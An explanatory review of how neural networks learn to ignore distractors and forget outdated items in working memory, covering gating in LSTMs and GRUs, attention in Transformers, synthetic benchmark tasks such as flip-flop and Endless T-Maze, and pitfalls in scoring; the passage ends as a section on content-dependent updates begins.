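# Whether neural networks can learn to ignore distractors and to forget on command

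## What ignoring and forgetting mean for a network, and the tasks that test them

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to the right answers. Many networks read sequences, such as text, speech or a machine's log, one item at a time. The right response to the current item depends on earlier ones, but usually only a few of them. In an example from *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025), a patient's blood pressure is 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. A network that has to report the current value must keep the 125, forget the 120 and the 128 as they go out of date, and ignore everything else in the chart.

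Psychologists study this kind of control in people as part of working memory, the small, short-lived store that holds items while a person carries out a task. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the term and several of the tests. In these tests, a distractor is a part of the input that the network must leave out of its later answers. Ignoring means never letting a part of the input affect what the network stores or answers. Forgetting means erasing or overwriting something the network stored earlier in the same input. In machine learning, "forgetting" can also mean deleting knowledge from a trained model or losing an old skill during training on a new one. Both of those involve changes to the weights, while the forgetting discussed here happens as a network reads a single input, without changing the weights.

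### State, gates and attention

A recurrent network stores everything it keeps from the past in its state, a set of numbers whose size stays the same however long the sequence is. At each step it computes a new state from the current input and the old state, and it cannot recover anything the new state leaves out. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) describes this as compression: a recurrent network is efficient because its state is small, but it works well only if the state still contains the information required to produce later answers.

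A gate controls what enters the state and what stays in it. It is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that the network computes from the input and multiplies into a signal. The usual formula is the sigmoid function:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = w·x + b

Here x is the input, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. At z = 0 the gate is half open, at 0.5. It lets through about 98% of the signal at z = 4 and about 2% at z = −4. The curve has no jumps, so training can open or close the gate gradually.

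Two gates are enough to show ignoring and forgetting in their simplest form. Suppose that a memory cell holds a number m and a candidate value c arrives:

new m = f × m + i × c

The input gate i scales the new value, and the forget gate f scales the value already in the cell. The cell ignores the new value when f = 1 and i = 0, and forgets the old value and stores the new one when f = 0 and i = 1. Intermediate gate values leave a mixture of the two.

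Attention follows a different plan. The network keeps separate vectors (lists of numbers) for every earlier item, and at each step works out how much of each item to read. Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*, give a plain account of the parts. Each position has a query, a key and a value. The match between the current query and the earlier keys settles where the network reads, and the values are the content that it reads there. In the standard form, which Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Tasklets*, use in their benchmark of small tests for network layers, position t gives position i the weight

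a(t,i) = exp(q_t·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t·k_j / √d)

where q_t is the query, k_i the key, d the number of entries in a key, and the sum runs over all positions j up to t. This operation, the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_i a(t,i) v_i.

In a simple example, the keys are single numbers, so d = 1. The query is 2, and the three blood-pressure readings have the keys 0, 0.5 and 1.5. The scores are 0, 1 and 3, and their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives the weights 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. The output is 0.042 × 120 + 0.114 × 128 + 0.844 × 125, or about 125.1.

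That is nearly right, but the old readings still contribute a little, because a softmax weight never reaches exactly zero. The weights also sum to 1, so many low-scoring old readings can together crowd out the current one. If the current reading scores 3 and eight old readings score 1 each, the old readings take 52% of the weight. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives this kind of crowding for a one-layer network and relates it to the errors of real language models.

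The Transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models, applies attention to every earlier token (a word or part of a word) in its input. Other networks apply attention to an external memory, an array of slots separate from the network's own units that the network can read, write to and erase.

### Never stored, erased, or still there and unread

Suppose a network reads A, then a distractor P, then B, and correctly answers "A B". It may never have stored P, or it may have stored P and later erased it, for instance by writing B in the same place. P may also still be in memory, with the network retrieving only A and B when it answers. The answer and the score are the same in all three cases.

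*Learning to Remember, Forget, and Ignore using Attention Control in Memory* (Jayram, Bouhadjar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of this ambiguity. A network with an external memory was trained to leave out distractors, and it learned two strategies. In "Skip", the network held its place in memory while the distractors went by. In "Overwrite", it stored them, then jumped back and wrote over them. Both strategies gave correct answers, and the researchers could distinguish them only by plotting the memory and the attention step by step. In the main tests, the memory also had room for every item, so a network that never erased anything could have passed too.

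Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. Lewis-Peacock, Kessler and Oberauer (2018), in *The removal of information from working memory*, distinguish input gating, which controls what enters working memory, from removal, which takes out what has already entered, and output gating, which selects the contents that affect behaviour. To claim removal, they require the experimenter to show that the item was in working memory beforehand and no longer is. A rival explanation is that the relevant items grow stronger and outcompete the irrelevant ones, which stay in memory. Lewis-Peacock and colleagues reject this for people, partly because the trace of an irrelevant item in brain recordings falls to baseline, and partly because people remember a second list better once a cue has made most of the first list irrelevant. But the rival explanation fairly describes softmax attention, where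 raising one token's score lowers every other token's weight without deleting anything.

A surprise question can help separate the cases. In one experiment that Lewis-Peacock and colleagues describe, people saw three letters and then usually recalled them or, if a number followed, counted down from it instead. In about 2% of trials, the number appeared but the experimenter then asked for the letters anyway. Recall was already extremely poor after two seconds. In other studies, items came back. For example, a magnetic pulse to the brain made an unattended item readable from brain signals again, but only while the person might still need it. Lewis-Peacock and colleagues therefore distinguish temporary removal, in which the item becomes inactive but keeps its link to the place or moment where it belongs, from permanent removal, which cuts the link. In a network, a temporarily removed item would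 count as still stored but unread.

Researchers can examine the inside of a network more directly than a person's brain. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a given item from the network's internal numbers. They can also replace some of those numbers with the ones from a different input and see whether the answer changes, a method known as activation patching. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but the network may not be using it. Guo and colleagues found that probes could still recover the current value when a model had answered with an old one. The answer alone therefore doesn't prove that a network has lost the right item or erased the wrong one.

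The question matters most for the Transformer. As Gu and Dao point out, attention does not compress the past at all, so the model stores the keys and values of the entire context. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, illustrates the consequence with the sentence *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*. A reader first thinks the man hunted the deer, and has to give up that reading at "ran". By then a Transformer has computed its vectors for "the deer" under the mistaken reading, and these vectors stay in the context unchanged. Vectors for later words can encode the correction, so the influence of the mistake depends on which vectors the model then attends to. The effect is not limited to unusual grammar. Ding also found that, in eight of nine models, a statement continued to influence predictions after a later sentence corrected it.

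An ordinary Transformer can ignore a token but cannot erase it as long as the text fits in its context window. Deeper layers may compute vectors that omit a distractor, but the distractor's original keys and values remain available to any later query that matches them.

### Tasks with command markers

Ignoring and forgetting are hard to measure in natural text because nobody can say exactly which words a good answer depends on. Researchers therefore use small artificial tasks with known rules.

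Jayram and colleagues built eight tasks, four of which bear directly on ignoring and forgetting. The items are random 8-bit patterns, with 2 to 4 control bits that carry command markers. A marker at the start of each stretch of input signals its type, and the network has to learn from examples what each marker means. In the strings below, letters stand for the bit patterns, an underscore is a blank step at which the network must produce an item, and a dot is a step whose output does not count. The marker symbols for the Ignore and Forget tasks follow MI-Prometheus' *problems*, the documentation of the software the researchers used to write the tasks.

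In the Ignore task, # opens a stretch to remember, % opens a stretch of distractors, and & calls for recall:

```
input    # A B % P # C % Q R & _ _ _
target   . . . . . . . . . . . A B C
```

In the Forget task the network must repeat each % stretch at once, when & appears, and recall all the # stretches at the end, when $ appears:

```
input    # A B % P Q & _ _ # C % R & _ $ _ _ _
target   . . . . . . . P Q . . . . . R . A B C
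```

The network no longer needs P, Q and R once it has repeated them. The task's name suggests that the network must then forget them, but the scoring doesn't measure whether it does.

Operation Span has the same layout as the Forget task, but instead of repeating each % item, the network must rotate it by half its length, so that 11010010 becomes 00101101. It must still repeat the # items unchanged at the end.

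In the Scratch Pad task, only the latest stretch counts. In the same notation:

```
input    # A B # C D # E F & _ _
target   . . . . . . . . . . E F
```

Here the arrival of each # makes everything before it obsolete.

### Tasks with registers, reads and lists

The reference-back task, in the text version of Traylor and colleagues, has two registers, each holding one symbol. Every step names a register and a symbol, and the network must say whether the symbol is the same as the one in that register or different. An instruction, "store" or "ignore", determines whether the new symbol then replaces the old one. Suppose register 0 starts with symbol 4 and register 1 with symbol 3:

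```
instruction   register   symbol   right answer
store         0          5        different
store         1          3        same
ignore        1          4        different
ignore        0          5        same
```

The last answer is "same" because the first line put symbol 5 into register 0. The network has to track each register separately, apply each "store" to the right one, and leave them all unchanged on "ignore" lines.

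The flip-flop task in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) reduces this to a single bit. A string alternates instructions with bits. The instruction w stores the next bit, i marks the next bit to be ignored, and r reads the stored bit, so the bit after r must equal the bit after the most recent w. For example, `w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0` is valid, but `w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0` is not, because the second write changed the stored bit to 1. Zuhri and colleagues use the same rule with a wider range of values in place of bits.

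Selective copying tests whether a network can ignore distractors, without requiring it to overwrite anything. The network reads a string with blanks at irregular intervals and must reproduce everything else in order. In an example from *Contextual Position Encoding* (2024), B is the blank, and the input `DBBCFBFBE` should yield `DCFFE`. In plain copying, each item returns after a fixed delay, so a network can succeed by tracking time. The irregular spacing in selective copying prevents this, and as Gu and Dao explain, the network has to look at what each token is. Noisy recall, which Zuhri and colleagues include in their benchmark, applies the same idea to key-value pairs. The network reads a list of pairs with distractors between and inside them, then must supply the value for a given key. For `4 n 6 n n 7 2`, where n is a distractor, the right response to 7 is 2 and to 4 is 6.

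In the last kind of task, the value of a key changes. Wang and Sun give a language model a stream of this sort:

```
visual art: Braque; tools: plunger; visual art: Pollock;
tools: hammer; visual art: Basquiat
```

The model must then report the current value of every key, here "Basquiat" and "hammer". The earlier values are distractors. In the main experiment the stream had 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each. At 400 values per key, 18,354 entries are outdated and 46 are current. Guo and colleagues use similar streams and sort the wrong answers by type, because answering with an old value of the right variable indicates a different fault from answering with another variable's value.

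### What each task requires

| Task | Contains inputs to ignore | Stored items go out of date | How a large memory can pass without erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore, selective copying, noisy recall | Yes | No | Store the distractors and read around them |
| Forget, Operation Span | No | Yes, after one use | Leave the used items where they are |
| Scratch Pad, updated key–value lists | No | Yes, on replacement | Keep every version and read the newest |
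| Flip-flop, reference-back | Yes | Yes, on replacement | Keep every write and find the latest one that applies |

A network with enough memory can solve any of these tasks without erasing anything, though this is easier in some than in others. In the Forget task, the used items arrived under a different marker from the ones the network needs at the end, so they can stay in memory without interfering. In the worked string above, six slots are enough to hold A, B, C, P, Q and R, not counting the markers. With five slots, the network has to overwrite P or Q to store R, so the task then tests forgetting.

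Keeping outdated items is more likely to cause errors in the Scratch Pad, flip-flop, reference-back and updated-list tasks, because an outdated item matches the same cue as the current one. For example, "visual art" matches Braque and Basquiat equally well. A network must either replace the old item or pick out the newest every time. A recurrent network with a small state has to replace it, since a single stored bit cannot be both 0 and 1, while a Transformer has to pick out the newest. A perfect score on the flip-flop task is therefore evidence of replacement in the first case and selection in the second, so anyone claiming that a network "learned to forget" needs to state how much memory it had.

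### The human tests behind them

Several of the tasks imitate tests that psychologists give to people. In the human version of Operation Span, participants alternate between seeing a letter and working out a sum, then recall the letters. In Reading Span, they read sentences and recall the last word of each. *Controlling Attention To Solve Working Memory Tasks Using a Memory-Augmented Neural Network* (Jayram, Bouhadjar and colleagues, 2019) adapts both tests and adds three new tasks, Ignore, Forget and Scratch Pad, to test the control of attention. The reference-back task comes from experiments in which people compare each letter or digit with a remembered one and follow a cue on whether to update the remembered one.

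Updated key–value lists are based on tests of proactive interference, in which older items make it harder to recall a similar, newer one. People in these tests have to recall the latest item paired with a repeated cue. Their recall gets worse at first and then levels off, which Wang and Sun attribute to an ability to unbind outdated pairs. They suspect language models lack this ability. The flip-flop task comes from automata theory, and selective copying comes from machine learning.

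Psychologists also separate two kinds of outside interference. *Differential Effects of Interruptions and Distractions on Working Memory Processes* (Zickerick, Thönes and colleagues, 2020) defines a distraction as an interfering stimulus that a person should ignore, and an interruption as one that requires a response. According to the review *Selective attention on representations in working memory*, filtering out a distraction seems to depend on suppression signals from the prefrontal cortex, while an interruption breaks the coordination between that region and the visual cortex, and the brain restores this coordination before recall. Interruption also appears to do more harm. In *Shielding working-memory representations from temporally predictable external interference*, people reproduced a remembered orientation after a delay, and the standardised effect on their errors was 0.90 for interruptions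 and 0.44 for distractions.

The Ignore task contains distractions in this sense. Operation Span contains interruptions, and the Forget task does too by the same definition, although it is labeled "distraction" in the software. The network has to process each P and then drop it, so it must store each P at least briefly rather than keep it out of memory entirely.

### What "reliably learned" can mean

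In the weakest sense, a network has learned a task if it is accurate on new strings of the same kind and length as those in training. The items are random, so a network cannot pass this test by memorising answers, but it can pass with a method that works only on short strings. All the networks that Jayram and colleagues compared reached perfect accuracy at the training lengths.

Length generalisation, correct performance on inputs longer than any in training, is a harder test. For the marker tasks with more than one kind of stretch, Jayram and colleagues trained on one to three stretches of one to six items and tested on fifty stretches of twenty items. Longer inputs can expose faults such as a forget gate stuck at 0.99, which keeps 90% of a stored value over ten steps, probably enough to answer correctly, but only 0.004% over a thousand steps.

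Researchers can also change the mix of items in the input while keeping its length fixed. Liu and colleagues trained on flip-flop strings in which about 80% of the instructions were to ignore, and tested on strings with 98% and with 10%. A write comes about every ten instructions in the training strings and about every hundred in the 98% strings. The selective copying test in *Contextual Position Encoding* used 256 blanks in training, then 128 or 512 in testing. Wang and Sun ran a test in which the number of old values grew while the input length stayed fixed, because long inputs may be hard for other reasons.

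Whether a network passes also depends on the accuracy required. Zuhri and colleagues count a task as solved at 90% accuracy. Liu and colleagues count anything below 100% as a failure, because a flip-flop is a component of longer computations in which errors build up. If a network gets each read right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of making no mistakes in a thousand reads.

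Accuracy figures also need a baseline. Jayram and colleagues score, in effect, the share of correct bits. Because the bits are random, blind guessing gets 50%, so a score of 50% on the Ignore task means that the network recovered nothing. Bit-wise scores in the middle of the range also make a network look better than it is. If 90% of bits are correct and the errors are scattered independently, only 43% of the 8-bit items are entirely correct. In the Forget task, if the # and % stretches are equally long, a network could repeat every % item perfectly, lose every # item, and still score 75%.

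In the reference-back task, about two thirds of the right answers are "different", so always giving that answer scores 66%. Traylor and colleagues also tried a rule that answers "same" whenever any earlier "store" line put that symbol in that register. This rule correctly skips the "ignore" lines but still counts a symbol after a newer one has replaced it, and it scores 80%. A network that scores 80% may therefore have learned to ignore but not to forget.

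Finally, the same network can succeed in one training run and fail in the next, depending on its seed, which sets the random starting point. The share of seeds that succeed is a separate measure from the accuracy of the best one. In their 2019 paper, Jayram and colleagues made ten runs for each network and task, and counted a run as successful if its error on longer validation strings fell below a fixed threshold. For the longest strings, they averaged accuracy over only the runs that converged, if any did. That average shows how accurate successful runs are, but not how often runs succeed. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since ten successes out of ten are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as low as 74%. With a hundred successes out of a hundred, that lower bound would be about 97%.

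## Gates in recurrent networks, trained by gradient or by reward

### Why a plain recurrent network loses old items

The simplest recurrent network has no gates. At each step it multiplies its old state by one set of weights and the new input by another, adds the results and squashes the sum into a limited range. For a state that is a single number, and leaving out the squashing, the update is

h_t = w·h_(t−1) + u·x_t

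Suppose w is 0.5 and an item adds 1 to the state. Ten steps later about 0.001 of it remains, while the latest input still counts in full. With w at 1 the item would last, but so would every distractor that came after it, all added into the same number. Changing u doesn't help, because u scales an input by the same amount every time, and the right amount depends on context. In the flip-flop task, a 0 has to enter the state after a "write" instruction but not after an "ignore" instruction.

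A larger network with squashing can get round this in principle, but training has trouble finding the solution. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, traced the trouble to the error signal. Training works out which weights to change by passing the error at the output back through the steps that led to it. Each step back multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the squashing function. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than 0.25, so along a single chain of units the signal shrinks whenever the weights are below 4. With weights of 2, it shrinks by at least half at each step, and less than a millionth is left after 20 steps. Other squashing functions and larger weights can make the signal grow out of control instead. When the signal fades, training adjusts the network to its most recent inputs, and the network learns almost nothing about the item it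 should have kept.

### The 1997 cell

The remedy was the long short-term memory, or LSTM, which is built around a unit that connects to itself with a fixed weight of 1 and no squashing function in the loop. The unit's content stays constant until an input adds to it, and an error signal passes back through it without shrinking.

This protects the content from fading, but not from distractors. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called this remaining problem the input weight conflict. The same incoming weight must switch the unit on for the item and later shield it from irrelevant inputs, so training pushes the weight up at some steps and down at others. The outgoing weight has a similar conflict, since it must read the content at the right moment and keep it from disturbing the rest of the network until then.

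Two gates take over these jobs, an input gate i and an output gate o:

s_t = s_(t−1) + i_t · g(z_t)

output_t = o_t · h(s_t)

Here s is the content of the cell, z is the weighted sum of its inputs, and g and h are squashing functions. The input gate lets items in and keeps distractors out, and the output gate should stay near 0 until the network has to recall the item. The network computes both gates from its current input and its own previous activity, so it can treat the same symbol differently in different contexts. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that such networks learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps, even with noisy input.

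### The forget gate and the problem of continual input

The 1997 cell can ignore inputs but has no direct way to erase what it has stored, because its f in the two-gate update of the previous section is always 1. To clear the cell, the network would have to add the exact negative of its contents. This did little harm as long as researchers trained on separate sequences and reset the state to zero between them.

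Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, took the resets away. In one of their tests, the network reads strings from a small artificial grammar, joined end to end in an unbroken stream, and predicts the next symbol. Each string has a T or a P near its start, and the same letter returns near its end:

```
B T ... T E B P ... P E B T ... T E
```

The network has to hold the letter through the middle of the string and drop it when the string ends. Suppose a cell adds 1 for a T and subtracts 1 for a P. This works for one string, but if the letters of three successive strings are T, T and P, the cell contains 1 during the third string, which is the value for a T. After a long run of Ts the content might reach 10, where the slope of a typical squashing function such as tanh is about 0.00000001. Hardly any error signal then gets through, so training cannot repair the fault.

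Gers and colleagues found that the original LSTM and the other recurrent networks they tried all failed on continual versions of standard tasks. Their solution was to replace the fixed weight of 1 with a forget gate that the network learns to control. In the notation now usual, where c is the cell's content, h the cell's output and σ the sigmoid, one step of the LSTM is

f_t = σ(W_f·[h_(t−1), x_t] + b_f)

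i_t = σ(W_i·[h_(t−1), x_t] + b_i)

o_t = σ(W_o·[h_(t−1), x_t] + b_o)

c̃_t = tanh(W_c·[h_(t−1), x_t] + b_c)

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × c̃_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

The brackets join the previous output and the new input into one list, and × multiplies entry by entry, so every cell has its own three gates. When the grammar string ends, f can drop to 0 and erase the letter, whichever letter it was.

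The LSTM with forget gates often failed to reach a perfect solution on the continual grammar task, although Gers and colleagues wrote that it solves the continual tasks "easily". According to the research-summary website Deep Paper, none of the training runs without forget gates reached a perfect solution, against 18% with them. Gradually lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, raised the success rate with forget gates to 62%.

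### How long a gate remembers, and where it should start

With its forget gate at a constant 0.99, a cell keeps 0.99^100, or 37%, of a value after 100 steps. At 0.999 it keeps 90%. Before training has had much effect, the weights are small and the offset b_f, also called the bias, largely determines the gate's value:

| Starting bias | Forget gate | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
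|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1% | practically nothing | practically nothing |
| 1 | 0.73 | 4% | practically nothing | practically nothing |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The error signal that travels back along the cell shrinks by the same factors. If a network's forget gates start at 0.5, almost no signal about an item from 100 steps earlier gets through by this route, so training is unlikely to teach the network to keep the item. A large enough positive starting bias on the forget gates avoids this problem. To keep about 37% of a value over T steps, the gate has to be 1 − 1/T, which corresponds to a bias of ln(T − 1), or 4.6 for 100 steps. A starting bias of 1 helps with gaps of a few steps but not much longer.

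A gate that starts with a very high bias is slow to learn to close. The slope of the sigmoid is f × (1 − f), which is 0.25 for a half-open gate, about 0.01 at 0.99 and about 0.001 at 0.999, so training changes a nearly fully open gate slowly. A starting bias high enough for long memory can therefore be too high for a task that requires prompt erasure.

### Networks that cannot forget

One way to test what gates contribute is to add them to a network that preserves everything. Jing, Gulcehre and colleagues did this with unitary and orthogonal networks in *Gated Orthogonal Recurrent Units* (2017). These networks update their state by operations like rotation, which never changes the length of the state vector, so old information and error signals both survive over long stretches.

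The same property makes it hard to discard anything. Suppose the state is an angle, an item turns it by 30 degrees, and a distractor turns it by another 50, to 80. Getting back to 30 takes a turn of −50. The network could produce that turn only if it had information about the distractor's effect, but it computes each turn from the new input alone. The 1997 LSTM cell, which adds to its state instead of turning it, has much the same difficulty.

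Jing and colleagues combined a rotating state with the gates of the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. The GRU makes one gate z do the work of two:

h_t = z_t × h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) × candidate_t

When the gate value z is near 1, the network keeps its old state and ignores the new input, and when z is near 0, it replaces the old state with a candidate state. A "reset" gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. The hybrid, called the gated orthogonal recurrent unit (GORU), uses a rotation to compute the candidate.

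The researchers gave four networks two tasks. In the copying task, the network receives ten symbols, followed by 200 blank steps, and must then reproduce the symbols. In the denoising task, which resembles selective copying, the ten symbols are placed at random in a noisy sequence of 200 steps, and the network must output them in order at the end.

| Network | Gates | Copying | Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
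| Unitary | No | Solved very quickly | Stuck at baseline |
| GRU | Yes | Stuck at baseline | Solved |
| LSTM | Yes | Stuck at baseline | Slower and worse than the GRU |
| GORU | Yes | Solved | Solved |

Together, the two tasks distinguish retaining information from ignoring distractors. The ungated network could hold ten symbols for 200 steps, so poor retention does not explain its failure at denoising. The GRU and LSTM had gates but could not learn to retain information over the long delay, as expected if their gates started half open, because a signal halved at every step is effectively zero after 200 steps (0.5^200).

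Jing and colleagues describe the denoising result as evidence about forgetting, which they define broadly enough to include filtering out noise. In the narrower terms used here, the task tests ignoring, because none of the ten symbols ever goes out of date. The gates' behavior on a related task, counting unmatched brackets among noise characters, fits this reading. The update gates of the GRU and GORU rose almost to 1 when noise arrived, which kept the noise out of the networks' state.

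The advantage of gates was also smaller on a less artificial problem, finding the shortest path through a graph. The ungated network got 66% right, the LSTM 61%, the GRU 74% and the GORU 75%, give or take three to five points. The LSTM has a forget gate but did no better than the ungated network, so having one evidently doesn't guarantee that a network will use it well.

### Gates that learn from reward

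The gates above learn by gradient descent, with an error signal that travels back through every step of the sequence. Brains probably don't learn this way, and neuroscientists have looked for a gate that could learn from a simpler signal, such as whether an action led to a reward.

Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly note in *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory* that neurons in the prefrontal cortex keep firing while an animal remembers something, because they excite one another. Such a memory store must resist distractors but also take in new information quickly, and these demands conflict. One early proposal was that a burst of dopamine, a chemical signal linked to reward, switches the store from holding to updating. But dopamine reaches the whole prefrontal cortex at roughly the same time, so it would switch every store to updating at once.

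The 1-2-AX task shows why that is a problem. A person or network reads a stream of digits and letters. If the latest digit was 1, the target is an A followed by an X. If it was 2, the target is a B followed by a Y:

```
input     1  A  X  B  Y  2  A  X  B  Y
target    .  .  yes .  no .  .  no .  yes
```

The network needs to remember the letter only briefly, but it must keep the digit until another digit replaces it. If a single gate controlled all of its memory, opening that gate to store the A could overwrite the 1, so the task needs at least two stores whose gates open separately.

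O'Reilly and Frank's 2006 model bases this selectivity on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that parallel loops of circuitry connect to the frontal cortex. The basal ganglia are thought to release a chosen movement by lifting an inhibition, and in the model they update memory in the same way. One loop can therefore store a letter while another keeps its digit unchanged. Hazy and colleagues report that the model and its relatives can simulate several tasks, including the 1-2-AX task and a version of the reference-back task.

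Dopamine then trains the gates to open at the right times instead of opening them directly. It signals a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward the model predicted. Opening or closing a gate becomes more likely in similar circumstances if a better result than predicted follows, and less likely if the result is worse. Every gate receives the same single number, positive or negative, which doesn't specify which item to store.

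### An agent that fails until its gate can learn

*One-shot learning of paired association navigation with biologically plausible schemas* (Kumar, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated rat in which the effect of such a gate is easy to measure. The rat gets a flavour cue and must run to where that flavour's reward is hidden. It learns six flavour-place pairs over 20 sessions. In the working-memory version, the cue lasts two seconds and disappears before the rat can move. One or two distractors (cues with no reward) then appear for a second each while it runs.

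The cue lives in a ring of 54 model neurons in which each active group keeps itself going. A distractor activates a different group and often overwrites the cue. Between the senses and the ring is a gate with two units, "update" and "maintain", which compete every 20 milliseconds. If "update" wins, the input reaches the ring, and otherwise it doesn't. The rule for changing a weight into either unit is

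change in weight = η × r × π × δ

Here η is a small learning rate, r is the activity of the neuron the weight comes from, and π is 1 if this unit won and 0 if it lost. The reward prediction error δ is roughly the reward just received plus any rise in the reward the agent expects. All the gate's weights start at zero, so before training the gate opens at random about half the time.

| Distractors per trial | Gate can learn | Seconds to reach the reward after 20 sessions |
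|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 56 |
| 1 | No | 133 |
| 2 | No | 178 |
| 1 | Yes | 71 |
| 2 | Yes | 87 |

These are averages over 480 simulations per condition, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Training the gate removed about four fifths of the delay that one distractor caused and three quarters of the delay from two. The benefit also carried over to new flavours. After a single session with two or six new pairs, agents with a trained gate, unlike those with an untrained one, spent more time at the right places than chance would predict, even with distractors.

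The gate may have learned only a simple rule about timing. In later sessions it was open about half the time during the cue and about a tenth of the time afterwards. The cue always came before the rat could move, the distractors always came after, and the neurons that signal the rat's position were silent during the cue. A rule such as "open before the run, close during it" would solve the task without telling flavours apart, which would also explain why the skill transferred so readily to new flavours. The Kumar experiment is therefore good evidence that reward can train a gate, but weaker evidence that reward can train a gate to respond to what an input is. The agent also has only one gate in front of one store, which would not be enough for the 1-2-AX task.

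### What networks do when nobody builds in a gate

A recurrent network may also learn to resist distractors without a gate. Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits*, trained networks to remember a direction between 0 and 360 degrees and report it after a delay. In half of the conditions, a second, irrelevant direction appeared during the delay.

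Networks trained without distractors remembered the direction to within 10 degrees on average, but failed when distractors appeared. Distractors far from the remembered direction caused more errors than near ones, while monkeys on the same task show the opposite pattern. These networks, at least, had to be trained with distractors to resist them.

The 20 networks trained with distractors resisted them in two ways. Their internal connections were more than twice as strong as the connections from the input, so a stored direction tended to persist when a new one arrived. Their units also changed which direction they responded to most between the cue and the end of the delay. By then, an input arriving through the same connections no longer lined up with the memory, and its effective pull had fallen to about 6% of the cue's. The shift in the units' activity was enough to make a later input weak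 and diffuse, without any change in the weights during the trial.

None of the trained networks used gating, so Zahorodnii and colleagues built networks by hand, each with one strategy. All of them could do the task. In the gating network, a group of relay units passes the cue to the memory, and the memory then inhibits the relay. In another network, slightly fewer than half the units receive the input reversed by 180 degrees, so a distractor pushes the two groups in opposite directions and its effects largely cancel out. Recordings from a motion-sensitive area of the macaque brain best matched a combination of these two designs and looked less like the networks trained by gradient descent.

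All of these solutions favour the input that arrives first. This works because the first direction is always the right one in this task, so the network never has to update its memory. A memory that shuts its gate as soon as it contains something would fail the flip-flop task at the second "write", unless another mechanism cleared it. The experiment shows several ways a network can learn to ignore distractors, but it doesn't test forgetting.

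### Can agents rewrite what they remember?

Tests of memory in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of right answers, have had a similar gap. Most require the agent to remember one cue until the end. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) designed tasks in which the agent has to replace the remembered cue with a new one.

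In their Endless T-Maze, a cue at the start of each corridor tells the agent to turn left or right at the end. The next corridor brings a new cue, and the old one becomes useless. An episode counts as a success only if the agent gets through every corridor. Guessing succeeds half the time with one corridor and about once in a thousand episodes with ten. The LSTM agent competed with a Transformer adapted to reinforcement learning, with an agent that has no memory, and with Fast and Forgetful Memory, which stores traces that fade exponentially. These are some of the success rates for corridors of ten steps, or of random length up to ten:

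| Corridors | Length | LSTM | Transformer | Fading traces | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Constant | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 10 | Constant | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 1 | Random | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Random | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | Random | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LSTM agent scored 1.00 in 13 of the 16 settings. Its worst score was 0.69, with a standard error of 0.31. The paper reports ten runs per setting, but ten success rates between 0 and 1 cannot produce a standard error that large. Two or three could, so at least this result probably comes from very few runs.

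Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the LSTM's lead to its learned forget gate. As evidence, they compared it with a GRU and a plain recurrent network. The plain network succeeded in only a few of the settings, the GRU in more, and the LSTM adapted best to corridor lengths it had not trained on. This is good evidence that gates help in general, but it is less clear that erasing is what matters, since gates also help a network hold a cue and learn from errors that come many steps later.

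A network can even pass the maze without a gate that responds to new cues. Suppose each cue adds +1 or −1 to a state that is multiplied by 0.9 at each step. After a ten-step corridor, the previous cue counts for 35% as much as the newest, and all earlier cues combined count for at most 54% as much, so the sign of the state always matches the newest cue.

The Transformer's failures with three or ten corridors are also weak evidence about rewriting, because it did no better than guessing with a single corridor, where there is nothing to rewrite. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that it trains unstably when rewards are rare. An October follow-up from the same group, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, suggests that the training settings were responsible. When the researchers tuned every agent afresh for a new maze, the same kind of Transformer scored between 0.92 and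 1.00. They also added S5, a network whose state fades at rates fixed by training. It scored at least 0.80 in every Endless T-Maze setting, which the LSTM did not. A forget gate that reacts to the input is therefore not the only way to succeed at this kind of rewriting.

### Updates that depend on the old content

The new maze requires more than replacing what is in memory. The agent sees a left or right cue and then walks over "runes", markers that can change the cue's meaning. An Invert rune reverses the direction the agent has to turn, while a NoOp rune is a distractor. If the agent erased the cue at an Invert rune, it could not work out the new value, which depends on the old one.

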